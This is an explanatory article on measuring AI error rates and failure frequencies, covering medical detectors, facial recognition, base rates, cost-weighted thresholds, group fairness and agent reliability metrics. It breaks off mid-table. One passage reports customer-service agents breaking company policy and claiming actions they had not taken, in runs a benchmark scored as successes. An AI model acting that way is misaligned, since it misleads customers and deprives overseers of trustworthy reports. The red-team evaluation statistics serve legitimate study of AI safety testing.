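# Measuring error rates and failure frequency in AI systems under uncertainty and stress

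## Errors, failures and the test sample

The error rate of an AI system is the share of cases it gets wrong. Its failure frequency is the expected number of failures in a given amount of use, such as a day, a mile or a million queries. Hospitals, carmakers, AI developers and regulators measure both to decide whether a system is fit for a job. They nearly always run the system on a limited set of cases, count the mistakes, and infer from the count how it will do on cases nobody has tried. "Error", "failure" and even "positive" mean different things to different testers, so the terms need clarifying first.

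### Four outcomes and two error rates

Radiology departments use software that searches head scans for bleeding inside the skull and flags suspicious scans for urgent review. Järlevi, Lindbom and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms*, ran three such programs on the scans of 3,902 emergency patients at a Stockholm hospital. Of these patients, 176 had a bleed and 3,726 did not. The best program produced these counts:

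| | Program flags the scan | Program does not flag the scan |
|---|---|---|
| Bleed (176) | 159 true positives | 17 false negatives |
| No bleed (3,726) | 39 false positives | 3,687 true negatives |

"Positive" and "negative" give the program's answer, "true" and "false" whether the answer was right. Two error rates follow, each with its own denominator:

False positive rate = false positives ÷ all truly negative cases = 39 ÷ 3,726 = 1.0%

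False negative rate = false negatives ÷ all truly positive cases = 17 ÷ 176 = 9.7%

The false negative rate is also called the miss rate. Medical papers usually report the complements of the two error rates, sensitivity (here 90.3%) and specificity (99.0%). Neither the false negative rate nor the false positive rate gives the share of flags that are wrong, which also depends on the base rate, the share of all scans that truly show a bleed. Counting true and false positives and negatives requires knowing which scans truly show a bleed. In Stockholm, experts re-examined the 385 scans on which at least one of two radiologists and three programs had reported a possible bleed. They took the other 3,517 as negative, so a bleed that all five missed would be counted as a true negative.

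A program that answers yes or no usually computes a score first and flags a case when the score reaches a threshold. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, studied a program that scores each mammogram (a breast X-ray) from 0 to 100. One make of machine supplied 11,773 of the mammograms, including 74 from women diagnosed with cancer after the screening or within the following year. On these mammograms, a threshold of 23 led the program to miss 7 cancers (a false negative rate of 9.5%) and raise about 2,700 false alarms (a false positive rate of 23.1%). At a threshold of 37, it missed 9 cancers (12.2%) and raised about 1,450 false alarms (12.4%). Raising the threshold always involves this trade-off because it can only remove flags, both correct and incorrect.

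Where to set the threshold depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. *Diagnostic performance and confidence of an optimized deep-learning algorithm* describes another brain-bleed detector, whose developers accepted more false alarms so that the software would miss fewer patients with bleeds. Adjusting the threshold cannot make a weak detector accurate, though. At their vendors' default settings, the other two Stockholm programs missed 39% and 36% of the bleeds and raised more than twice as many false alarms as the best one.

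Which answer counts as "positive" is a convention. Suppose the hospital used the same software to pick out scans that can safely wait, and called "no bleed" the positive finding. The 17 missed bleeds would become false positives and the 39 false alarms would become false negatives. The false positive rate would rise from 1.0% to 9.7% and the false negative rate would fall from 9.7% to 1.0%, even though the software's outputs were the same. Park, Oh and colleagues (2026) simulated a similar use in *Evaluating an AI-assisted triage workflow for retinal diseases*, where software clears healthy-looking photographs of the retina and no eye doctor ever sees them. One could fairly describe that software as a detector of disease or as a detector of healthy eyes. An error rate is therefore clearer when quoted with the event it counts, such as a missed bleed or a needless alarm.

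### What counts as a failure

Chatbots and agents, which are programs that carry out tasks by themselves with tools such as databases and web browsers, do not sort cases into two categories, so the tester has to define which outcomes count as failures. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) uses the definition from an international software engineering standard, under which a system fails when it loses the ability to perform a required function or cannot perform within specified limits. How well this definition works depends on the quality of the written requirements and limits.

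The definition of failure can greatly change the measured failure rate. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) tested three language models as customer service agents on τ-bench, a benchmark of airline and retail requests in which the agent must follow a written company policy. The benchmark scores whether the agent completed the task. The paper then checked the same runs for other things, including whether the agent had obeyed the policy, described it correctly, and done what it told the customer it had done. Between 27% and 78% of the runs that the benchmark had scored as successes contained at least one violation. For an agent with a 60% success rate, counting these runs as failures would raise the failure rate from 40% to somewhere between 56% and 87%. The exact figures deserve some caution, because the judge that looked for violations was GPT-5, one of the three models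 tested, but it is hard to doubt that the definition changes the rate by tens of percentage points.

A single count also lumps unlike events together. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that an average success rate does not distinguish a formatting slip from a deleted file. They score task completion separately from breaches of constraints, such as a ban on destructive operations, and grade each breach by severity. Testers can treat abstention as either reliable behaviour or a failure, provided they decide before counting. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) count it as reliable behaviour when a system detects that its reasoning is incomplete and passes the case to a person. A company that bought the system to save staff time might count the same event as a failure.

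The conditions of use matter as much as the definition. Developers of self-driving cars specify an "operational design domain", the conditions under which the car should behave properly, and Khlaaf proposes that developers of other AI systems do the same. The mammography program's miss rate, for example, has to be given for a particular make of machine. At the threshold of 23, the program missed 9.5% of the cancers on images from one make and 34% on images from another. The second figure is rough because it is based on only 35 cancers, but across thousands of images the program's scores were also lower on that machine, with a median of 3 against 10.

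Pan and colleagues insist that a failure count is not a rate without a measure of exposure, the amount of use in which the failures occurred. They suggest miles, task-hours or tool calls as units. They illustrate this with California's records of "disengagements", occasions on which a self-driving test car left autonomous mode. Ranking the manufacturers by number of disengagements gives a different order from ranking them by disengagements per mile.

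Public lists of AI incidents have the same gap. According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), a raw incident count mixes at least three things: how readily people report incidents, how much they use the systems, and how often a given amount of use does harm. If use of a chatbot doubles and the press becomes twice as likely to report each incident, reports quadruple even though each conversation is as safe as before.

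A tester can't check the claim "the agent fails 2% of the time" because it doesn't specify which tasks it covers or what counts as a failure. A checkable version is "Of the refund requests that customers make in English, 2% end in a payment that the company's policy forbids."

### The system's errors and the test's errors

False alarms and missed bleeds are errors a system makes about cases, but a test of the system can also give the wrong result. Suppose a developer must show that a model's failure probability is at most 1 in 2,000. Failure probability means the chance that one use, drawn at random from the stated conditions, ends in the defined failure. The test may pass a model whose true failure probability exceeds the target (a false certification) or fail a model that meets the target (a false rejection).

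People confuse the software's errors with the evaluation's errors partly because the same terms apply to both. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) weighs deploying an unsafe model against delaying needlessly, and calls the first a false negative. This usage is consistent, since an evaluation is itself a detector of unsafe models, but a reader who has just learned that a false negative is a missed bleed will probably find it confusing. The two kinds of error can also occur separately in practice. A hospital could run a faultless test of the head-scan software and correctly learn that it misses about one bleed in ten. More testing would make that finding more certain but would not help the software catch more bleeds.

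### The test as a random sample

To put numbers on the test's errors, statisticians treat the test as a random sample. Each test case is a trial. Every trial has the same probability *p* of ending in a failure, and the trials are independent, meaning that the outcome of one does not change the chances in another. The probability of seeing exactly *k* failures in *n* trials is then

P(*k* failures) = [*n*! ÷ (*k*! (*n* − *k*)!)] × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

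where *n*! stands for *n* × (*n* − 1) × … × 1, and 0! equals 1. This is the binomial model. The last two factors give the chance of one particular sequence of outcomes with *k* failures in it, and the part in square brackets counts how many such sequences there are. For no failures at all, the formula shrinks to (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Suppose a test has 520 trials, the size of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, and a model passes if it produces no harmful answer. A model that fails once in 1,000 uses, twice the target rate of 1 in 2,000, passes with probability 0.999⁵²⁰, or 59%, so the test is more likely than not to certify it falsely. A model that fails exactly once in 2,000 uses meets the target but fails the test with probability 1 − 0.9995⁵²⁰, or 23%.

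These figures hold only if the trials are independent and it is clear what counts as a trial. Kaur takes an example from the model card (the developer's published description) of Anthropic's Claude 2. On 4 of 328 test prompts, the model gave a response that was scored as more harmful than a standard refusal. But the testers had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in total. If a prompt was counted when at least one of its five responses was harmful, the share of harmful responses could be anywhere between 0.24% (4 in 1,640) and 1.2% (20 in 1,640). That share matters because users receive individual responses. The 1,640 responses are also not independent, because a prompt that draws one harmful response is likely to draw another. For the same reason, Kaur counts a hundred prompts from an expert as one trial if the expert adapts each prompt to the last reply.

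Khlaaf's more basic objection is to describing software failures as random at all. Hardware components fail at random, at rates that engineers have measured, whereas a software failure is caused by the design and goes away only when somebody changes the design. This is right about causes, and an engineer cannot learn from a failure rate what to repair. The binomial model, however, requires only that the cases arrive at random, not that the machine behave randomly. A program that always misses very small bleeds and never misses large ones has a definite miss rate, which is the share of very small bleeds among the bleeds it is given.

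That share can differ between the test and the hospital. The test distribution is the mix of cases the tester draws from, and the operating distribution is the mix in real use. A test result can mislead for two reasons. The sample may be small, so that chance affects the result. More trials reduce this uncertainty, and a confidence bound shows how much remains. The sample may also fail to resemble real use, and more trials from the same source do not correct that.

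NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 summary of statistical guidance from the US standards institute, makes a related distinction between accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions and accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Estimates of the second are more uncertain because they also depend on which questions the benchmark happens to contain. Even the wider population includes only questions like those in the benchmark, and users may ask other kinds.

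The US Food and Drug Administration cleared a program that looks for blood clots in the lungs after a test on 499 cases, in which it caught 94.9% of the clots. The 95% confidence interval, which allows for the small sample, ran from 91.0% to 97.4%. Mansuri, Chavoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Site Real-World Performance of Commercial AI for Pulmonary and Incidental Pulmonary Embolism*, then checked 30,678 scans from routine use in an American health system and found that the program had caught 86.8%, well below the bottom of that interval. They warn that the two results are not directly comparable, because the patients differed and the vendor may have updated the software in between. They also judged the program against the reports of radiologists who could see its flags, which probably made it look more accurate than it was.

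Still, a difference in the mix of cases could by itself produce this kind of gap. The program caught 91.2% of clots in the large arteries and 72.9% of those in the smallest branches. With four large clots to every small one, it would miss 12.5% of all clots. With the proportions reversed, the same program would miss 23.4%. The summary published with the clearance does not give the location of the clots, so readers cannot tell from it what the mix was in the 499 cases.

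Kaur describes an extreme case in which all of a model's failures lie in one kind of request, which the test almost never draws and users almost always make. Even a very large test will find no failures, but the model will fail nearly every time somebody uses it. Only an assumption about how the distributions of test requests and user requests are related rules this out, and that assumption needs support from something other than the test's failure count.

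## Choosing error metrics when mistakes are costly

Four in five of the scans that the best Stockholm program flagged showed a bleed. If a clinic ran the same program on people without symptoms, one in a thousand of whom had a bleed, only about 8% of the flags would be correct, even with both error rates unchanged. The share of flags that are correct is called the positive predictive value, or precision, and it is often what the person responding to a flag most wants to know.

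### From error rates to predictive values

Suppose a system examines *N* cases and the base rate is π. Of the *N* × π truly positive cases, it flags a share equal to its sensitivity. Of the *N* × (1 − π) truly negative cases, it flags a share equal to its false positive rate. Dividing the correct flags by all the flags cancels *N*:

Positive predictive value = (π × sensitivity) ÷ [π × sensitivity + (1 − π) × false positive rate]

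With a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%, a million cases give these results:

| Base rate | Correct flags | False flags | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450,000 | 25,000 | 94.7% |
| 1% | 9,000 | 49,500 | 15.4% |
| 0.01% | 90 | 49,995 | 0.18% |

When the base rate drops from 1% to 0.01%, the number of correct flags falls a hundredfold, but the number of false flags hardly changes because almost every case is negative either way. Even if the system caught every positive case, only 0.20% of its flags would be correct at the lower base rate. To make half of them correct, the developer would have to cut the false positive rate from 5% to about 0.009%.

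The negative predictive value is the share of unflagged cases that are truly negative, and it tends to make a system look better than it is when positives are rare. In the example with a base rate of 1%, it is 99.9%, but 99% of all cases were negative to begin with.

### What each summary number hides

Accuracy is the share of cases a system gets right. At a base rate of 1%, a program that never flags anything is 99% accurate, while the detector in the table is 95% accurate.

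Accuracy also counts a miss and a false alarm equally. Singh, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Fusion Under Component Failure*, tested detectors of AI-generated images on 1,000 real photographs of faces and 1,000 synthetic ones. A single detector and an ensemble, which merged that detector's score with four others, each made 106 mistakes, for an accuracy of 94.7%. The single detector missed 99 synthetic faces and flagged 7 real ones, while the ensemble missed 40 and flagged 66. If 1% of the images in a stream were synthetic, 57% of the single detector's flags would be correct, compared with 13% of the ensemble's.

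Those two percentages were calculated from the test's error rates, and the 57% depends on only seven false positives. With 14, it would have been 39%. Singh and colleagues also found that the real photographs they checked all had one JPEG compression setting and the synthetic ones another, so a program could have told them apart by compression alone. On a separate set of 80 screenshots, the researchers could not distinguish any detector's performance from chance. The study is therefore a poor guide to which detector to buy, but the calculation applies to any two detectors with these error rates.

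A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows performance across all thresholds instead of just one. It plots sensitivity against the false positive rate as the threshold falls from a level where the system flags nothing to one where it flags everything. The area under the curve, or AUC, equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The single image detector had an AUC of 0.996 and the ensemble 0.990, yet one of them produces mostly false flags when synthetic images are rare.

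The area covers the whole curve, including false positive rates that no user would accept. Two invented detectors make the problem plain:

- Detector A scores 60% of the positive cases above every negative case. It cannot tell the other 40% from negative cases.
- Detector B scores 60% of the negative cases below every positive case. It cannot tell the other 40% from positive cases.

With either detector, the positive case is certain to score higher in 60% of random pairs of one positive and one negative case, and has an even chance of scoring higher in the rest. Both areas under the ROC curve are therefore 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8.

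Suppose that 100 people in a crowd of 10,000 are positive. Police looking for wanted people would choose A, because it lets them find 60 of the 100 with no false alarms. To find 60 with B, they would also have to flag about 2,400 others. An eye clinic that wants to send healthy patients home without seeing a doctor would choose B, because it lets the clinic clear 5,940 healthy people without missing anyone who is sick. The clinic couldn't safely clear anyone with A, because even its lowest scores include both sick and healthy people.

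A precision-recall curve plots the positive predictive value against sensitivity, which machine-learning papers call recall. It leaves out the true negatives that inflate accuracy, so a large number of false alarms is easy to see. However, the curve holds only for the base rate in the test. On the half-synthetic test set, the area under this curve was 0.996 for the single image detector and 0.990 for the ensemble, so the two again barely differed.

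Testers who can tolerate few false alarms often report the miss rate at a fixed low false positive rate. According to the trade publication Policing Insight, the 16 leading algorithms in NIST's evaluation of face recognition all miss fewer than 1% of matches when false positives are held at 0.3%. This compares systems at only one false positive rate, so that rate has to suit the intended use. At 0.3%, a camera that scanned 500,000 faces would raise about 1,500 false alerts. A threshold that gives 0.3% on the test images may give a different rate on other images. When 12 British breast-screening sites ran Google's mammography program on current cases, the mix of cases had shifted and the program needed a new threshold, according to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*.

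### Putting a price on mistakes

None of these measures takes account of how much harm each mistake does. Let C_FP be the cost of a false positive and C_FN the cost of a false negative, both compared with deciding the case correctly. If a case has probability *p* of being positive, flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C_FP, and leaving it has an expected cost of *p* × C_FN. Flagging is cheaper when

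(1 − *p*) × C_FP < *p* × C_FN

which rearranges to

*p* > C_FP ÷ (C_FP + C_FN)

The probability above which a system should flag a case depends only on how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. If a miss is 19 times as bad, the system should flag every case with a probability above 5%. If they are equally bad, it should flag cases above 50%.

The rule works only if *p* is a calibrated probability, meaning that about 20% of the cases given a 20% probability turn out to be positive. Many detectors' scores are not calibrated. With equal numbers of real and synthetic faces, and if both kinds of error count equally, the right threshold for a calibrated probability is 0.5, but the single image detector did best with a threshold of about 0.32. Even a calibrated score needs correcting when the base rate changes. A score of 0.9 from a half-synthetic test set means the odds that the image is synthetic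 are 9 to 1. If only 1% of images are synthetic, the odds are 99 times lower, or 1 to 11, which is a probability of about 8%.

The same cost ratio gives a way to compare whole systems, called net benefit:

Net benefit = [correct flags − (C_FP ÷ C_FN) × false flags] ÷ number of cases

A system that flags nothing has a net benefit of zero. Among 10,000 images including 100 synthetic ones, the single detector would catch about 90 synthetic images and wrongly flag 69 real ones, while the ensemble would catch 96 and wrongly flag 653. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the single detector's net benefit is equivalent to catching 87 synthetic images with no false alarms, and the ensemble's to catching 63. If a miss is 200 times as bad, the ensemble is better, with 93 to the single detector's 90. The two are equal at a ratio of 99. AUC does not show that the better choice depends on this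 ratio.

Both formulas give every false alarm the same weight. But people who keep answering false alarms begin to respond slowly or not at all, which is known as alarm fatigue. *AI Triage Catches Deterioration But Triggers False Alarms* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a systematic review of 27 studies of digital triage, in which software helps decide how urgently patients need care. The review's modelling suggested that, per 10,000 emergency visits, AI would prevent 12 to 38 missed cases of critical illness and add 45 to 120 false alarms.

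That is between one and ten extra false alarms for each patient caught. These figures are projections from studies that disagreed widely, and they do not show how staff would behave after months of extra alarms. Suppose a hospital lowers the threshold so that sensitivity rises from 80% to 90%, but the added false alarms lead staff to act on only 80% of alarms, down from 95%. A test of the software alone would show an improvement, even though the share of critically ill patients who get help in time would fall from 76% to 72%.

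### When nobody agrees on the price

One objection is that nobody knows C_FP and C_FN. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* notes that a false positive in breast screening can cause anxiety and an unnecessary invasive procedure. A false negative can delay diagnosis until the cancer is more likely to be fatal. These harms fall on different women, and some people would deny that they can be measured in the same unit.

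People who disagree about the ratio can often still agree on the choice. The single detector is the better choice whether they think a missed synthetic image is five or fifty times as bad as a false alarm, because the choice changes only at a ratio of 99. Any choice also implies a view of the ratio, even if nobody states it. In a retrospective study of 115,973 British mammograms, Google's program had a sensitivity of 54.1%, against 43.7% for the first radiologist to read each image, and a specificity of 94.3%, against 95.2%. The program therefore raised about five extra false alarms for each extra cancer it found. A screening service that accepts this exchange has judged that a missed cancer is at least five times as bad as a false alarm.

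Sometimes a trial finds that one kind of error falls and the other does not rise, so there is no trade-off to weigh. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, AI software sorted the mammograms into those needing one reader and those needing two, and marked suspicious areas. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it. The false positive rate was 1.5% in both groups.

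The radiologists still made the decisions, so these are error rates of people working with software. AI support also cut their reading workload by 44%, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews interim results for the first 80,033 women. With AI, radiologists recalled 22 women per 1,000 for further tests and found 6.1 cancers. Without it, they recalled 20 and found 5.1. Because cancer is rare, a 1.5% false positive rate meant that roughly three recalls in four were false alarms in both groups.

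The gain in sensitivity needs careful reading because the difference in missed cancers could easily be due to chance. The trial counted a cancer as missed if doctors diagnosed it between screening rounds or within two years of the last one. There were 1.55 of these "interval" cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The trial was designed only to show that AI would not raise the rate by more than 20%. It met that test because the 95% confidence interval for the change ran from a 35% fall to an 18% rise.

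Most of the gain in sensitivity came from extra cancers found at screening, 6.4 per 1,000 against 5.0. Had interval cancers stayed at 1.76 per 1,000, sensitivity would still have risen to about 78%. Random assignment should have given the two groups about the same number of cancers, so many of the extra ones were probably either early finds that would have surfaced after the two years or cancers that would never have caused harm. Neither error rate includes the harm of treating the second kind. The European paper favors early detection as the explanation, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes.

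### Capping one error: live facial recognition

People who refuse to put both harms on one scale can cap one error rate and minimize the other. The statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson worked out the best way to do this in 1933. Their method is to compute how many times as often each possible case occurs among positives as among negatives, then flag cases in descending order of that ratio until the false positive rate reaches the cap. Because this order gives the most detections per false alarm, no other rule within the same cap has a lower miss rate.

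British police have a cap on false alerts from live facial recognition, in which cameras compare passers-by with a watchlist. Guidance from the College of Policing suggests that fewer than 1 in 1,000 people who are not on the list should trigger an alert. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) tested one system on video from summer 2022, in which 401 recruited people walked past police cameras in London and Cardiff 3,988 times in total. To count hits, the laboratory added the walkers' photographs to a list of about 180,000 custody images. To count false alerts, it used the custody images alone, so any alert on a walker was wrong. Police watchlists are shorter, and the laboratory assumed that the false alert rate falls in proportion to the length of the list.

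| Threshold | Listed people recognised | False alerts, 180,000 images | Estimated false alerts, 18,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 93.8% | 1.20% | 1 in 830 |
| 50 | 91.7% | 0.52% | 1 in 1,900 |
| 55 | 89.3% | 0.17% | 1 in 5,700 |
| 60 | 86.7% | 0.05% | 1 in 20,000 |

With a list of 18,000, a police force that strictly followed Neyman and Pearson would set the threshold a little above 45. Some forces have used 55, which keeps false alerts well under the cap but misses a few more wanted people.

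A cap's weakness is that choosing it still requires a judgment about relative harm. Suppose 1 in 1,000 passers-by is on the list. Per million people, moving the threshold from 50 to 55 avoids about 350 false alerts and loses 24 correct ones. A force that prefers 55 is treating the avoidance of about 15 false alerts as at least as important as catching one suspect. A cap on a rate also doesn't limit the total number of false alerts. Police scanned 4.6 million faces in England and Wales in 2024, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, so the cap would have permitted about 4,600 false alerts.

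Police have done far better than that in actual use. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports 962 arrests and 10 false alerts from more than three million faces in the year to September 2025, a false positive rate of 0.0003%. According to POST, the system raised 2,077 alerts, so 99.5% were correct.

The false positive rate is not very informative by itself, as a trial at London railway stations shows. In February 2026, British Transport Police began scanning passengers for people wanted by the police or the courts, or subject to court orders. By June the cameras had scanned over 330,000 faces and raised one alert, which was false (Big Brother Watch, *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations*, 2026). That is again a false positive rate of 0.0003%, but here none of the alerts was correct. By September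 the force had scanned more than 500,000 faces at a cost of £320,000 and made no arrests directly from the technology (Liang, *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*, 2026). Perhaps hardly anyone on the watchlist used those stations. The cameras may also have missed some who did, but misses can't be counted in a live deployment as they were in the laboratory, where the testers knew who was walking past.

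Big Brother Watch, a campaign group, has long argued that police should publish the share of facial recognition alerts that are wrong. Its best example is a deployment at Oxford Circus in 2020, when cameras scanned 8,600 faces and raised eight alerts, seven of them false. The false positive rate was only 0.08%. The criticism was fair at the time, because 150 of the London force's 175 matches up to May 2023 had been false. The force's recent record is very good by the group's preferred measure, provided that police correctly judge which alerts are true, which the group disputes. Both figures are worth publishing, because a passer-by not on the watchlist needs the false positive rate to know the risk of a wrongful alert, while an officer deciding whether to stop somebody needs the positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are correct.

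The laboratory's false alert rates are rough, because all seven false alerts at threshold 55 came from three people. ID Tech Wire reports an evaluation of Corsight software in Essex, where police scanned more than 353,000 faces at that threshold and none of the 173 alerts was false. The laboratory's rates would imply about 60 false alerts with a watchlist of 18,000 and about 6 with a watchlist of 1,800. Either the Essex watchlist was short or the laboratory's rates are too high.

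### Error rates by group

A system can stay under its cap on average and exceed it for one group. At threshold 50, the National Physical Laboratory recorded false alerts on 2.67% of black women's passes and on none of the white participants' passes. Scaled to a watchlist of 18,000, the rate is about 1 in 375 for black women, compared with 1 in 1,900 overall. The laboratory judged the system inequitable at that setting. At threshold 55 it found no statistically significant difference between groups, but with only seven alerts, from three people, the test was very unlikely to detect one.

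Eight of the London force's ten false alerts involved black people, according to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*. The force replied that the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. Whether the imbalance is significant depends on what share of the people scanned were black. The binomial formula gives a 5% chance of eight or more in ten if half were black, and about a 1 in 600 chance if 30% were. The make-up of the watchlist also matters, because having more black faces on it creates more chances of a false match with a black passer-by.

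The software that police use to search the national database of custody photographs has shown larger gaps. In tests by the National Physical Laboratory, its false positive rates were 0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for black people, according to the technology news site DIGIT. The testers said these rates occurred in a limited set of circumstances. An average over everyone would hide the more than hundredfold difference between the rates for white and black people. The Home Office responded by buying a new algorithm, which it says has settings with no significant variation between groups.

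Better software can narrow gaps like these, but no software can get around a conflict between two common ideas of fairness. One is that a score should be calibrated in every group, so that a 20% risk means 20% for everybody. The other is that error rates should be the same in every group. When base rates differ, a system generally cannot satisfy both. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a general version in 2016, and the core of it is short. Let *x* be the average score of a group's truly positive members and *y* the average score of its truly negative members. If the scores are calibrated, their average over the whole group must equal the base rate π:

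π*x* + (1 − π)*y* = π, and therefore *y* ÷ (1 − *x*) = π ÷ (1 − π)

If two groups have different base rates, the right-hand side differs between them, so *x* and *y* cannot both be the same in the two groups unless prediction is perfect, with *x* equal to 1 and *y* equal to 0.

The same conflict arises with simple flags. Take two groups of 1,000 people with base rates of 20% and 10%, and suppose that in both groups the system catches 80% of the positives and 80% of its flags are correct. In the first group, it flags 160 people correctly and 40 wrongly, so the false positive rate is 40 in 800, or 5%. In the second, it flags 80 correctly and 20 wrongly, for a rate of 20 in 900, or 2.2%. An innocent person in the first group is therefore more than twice as likely to be flagged as one in the second. Raising the second group's false positive rate to 5% would remove that difference, but then only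 64% of the flags in that group would be correct. There is a good case for equal false positive rates in police stops, because innocent people bear the harm. For a doctor deciding whom to treat, a risk score that means the same thing for every patient is more useful.

### What EU law asks providers to declare

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, and their providers must declare the accuracy levels and relevant accuracy metrics in the instructions for use. The article does not specify which metrics are relevant, so a provider might declare only overall accuracy or AUC. A hospital or police force could not work out from either figure how many of its alarms would be false. Buyers could calculate this with their own base rate if providers declared the false positive and false negative rates at the recommended threshold, separately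 for the main groups of people.

The duty does not apply yet, because an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as remote facial recognition, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already subject to EU safety law, such as medical devices.

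## From a failure probability to a failure frequency

A chatbot that fails once in a million queries will fail about once a day if it answers a million queries a day. If each use fails with probability *p*, then over *n* uses

Expected failures = *n* × *p*

If the uses are also independent, the binomial model gives

P(at least one failure) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

At a million queries a day, the two formulas give these results:

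| Failure probability per query | Expected failures per day | At least one failure in a day | At least one failure in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | almost certain | almost certain |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 | 63% | almost certain |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.01 | 1% | 97% |

The first formula holds even when failures come in bunches, but the second does not. Suppose a chatbot's failures always came in batches of a hundred, each with a single cause, such as a trick that spread among users. At a million queries a day, a failure rate of one per million would still average one failure a day, but about 99 days in 100 would have none.

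Failures also compound within a single task. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and any mistake ruins the result, it completes 82% (0.99²⁰) of 20-step tasks and 37% of 100-step tasks. To complete 99% of the 20-step tasks, it would need to get 99.95% of steps right.

This estimate is too pessimistic for an agent that notices its mistakes. An agent that repaired half of them in time would complete 90% of the 20-step tasks. According to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, agents can finish longer tasks than before mainly because they are more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes.

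### Failures per mile

Pan and colleagues divided California's disengagement counts by the miles driven. Their data cover 479 disengagements that four companies reported from tests on public roads between December 2017 and November 2019:

| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Change in rate per month | Dispersion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | −2.1% | 2.03 |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | −7.0% | 1.09 |
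| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | +0.8% | 1.12 |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | −13.6% | 2.99 |

Waymo had the most disengagements and the lowest rate, because its cars drove about 2.7 million miles. Zoox's drove fewer than 100,000.

The dispersion column shows how far the failures cluster. When failures occur independently at a steady rate, the number in a month follows a Poisson distribution, in which the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) equals the mean. To check this, Pan and colleagues fitted a trend to each company's monthly counts, allowing for mileage, and computed

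Dispersion = sum over months of [(observed − expected)² ÷ expected] ÷ degrees of freedom

The degrees of freedom are the number of months minus two, because two numbers describe the trend. Independent failures would give a dispersion of about 1. Waymo's counts had twice that dispersion and Pony AI's had three times. Pan and colleagues mention changes in the fleet and the mix of routes as possible causes, and a faulty software release would have a similar effect.

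Clustering makes trends less certain. Under the Poisson model, Waymo's 2.1% monthly fall looks like borderline evidence of improvement. When the margin of error accounts for clustering, the data are consistent with anything from a fall of about 5% a month to a rise of 1%. The improvements at Cruise and Pony AI remain evident after the same correction. These trends don't measure crash risk, because a disengagement is not a crash and the records omit dangerous driving that nobody interrupted.

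Clustering also matters for planning. If a service averages 10 failures a day and they follow the Poisson model, about one day in 290 has 20 or more failures. With a dispersion of 3, as at Pony AI, this rises to one day in 17 under a standard model for clustered counts (the negative binomial).

### Passing once and passing every time

An average success rate does not show whether an agent fails on the same tasks each time. Two measures do. Pass@k is the share of tasks that an agent solves at least once in *k* tries, and pass^k is the share that it solves in all *k*. Two systems with the same average can score very differently:

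| | Average success | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always solves half its tasks, never the rest | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Solves every task half the time | 50% | 99.6% | 0.4% |

A programmer who can run an agent eight times and keep whichever attempt works would prefer the second system. An airline would prefer the first, because customers with the same request would get the same treatment, and staff could take over the tasks the system never solves.

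Real agents fall in between. The evaluation organisation METR runs each of its software tasks six times per model. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third and sometimes solved the rest, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. If it solved each task in the last group half the time, its average would be 50%, its pass@8 67% and its pass^8 33%. Raising the average to the eighth power would give a far lower pass^8 of 0.4%, because that calculation assumes every task is equally hard for the agent.

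### Twelve measures of agent reliability

Repeated runs are one part of the most thorough attempt so far to measure the reliability of agents. Rabanser and colleagues took four dimensions from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries and divided them into twelve metrics. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* lists the scores, on which 1 is the best possible:

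| Dimension | Metric | What it measures | Range over 15 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether runs of a task all succeed or all fail | 0.55–0.87 |
| | Action mix | Whether runs use the same kinds of action | 0.77–0.90 |
| | Action order | Whether they use them in the same order | 0.58–0.78 |
| | Resources | Whether time and cost stay similar | 0.68–0.81 |
| Robustness | Faults | Success when tools fail, relative to normal | 0.81–1.00 |
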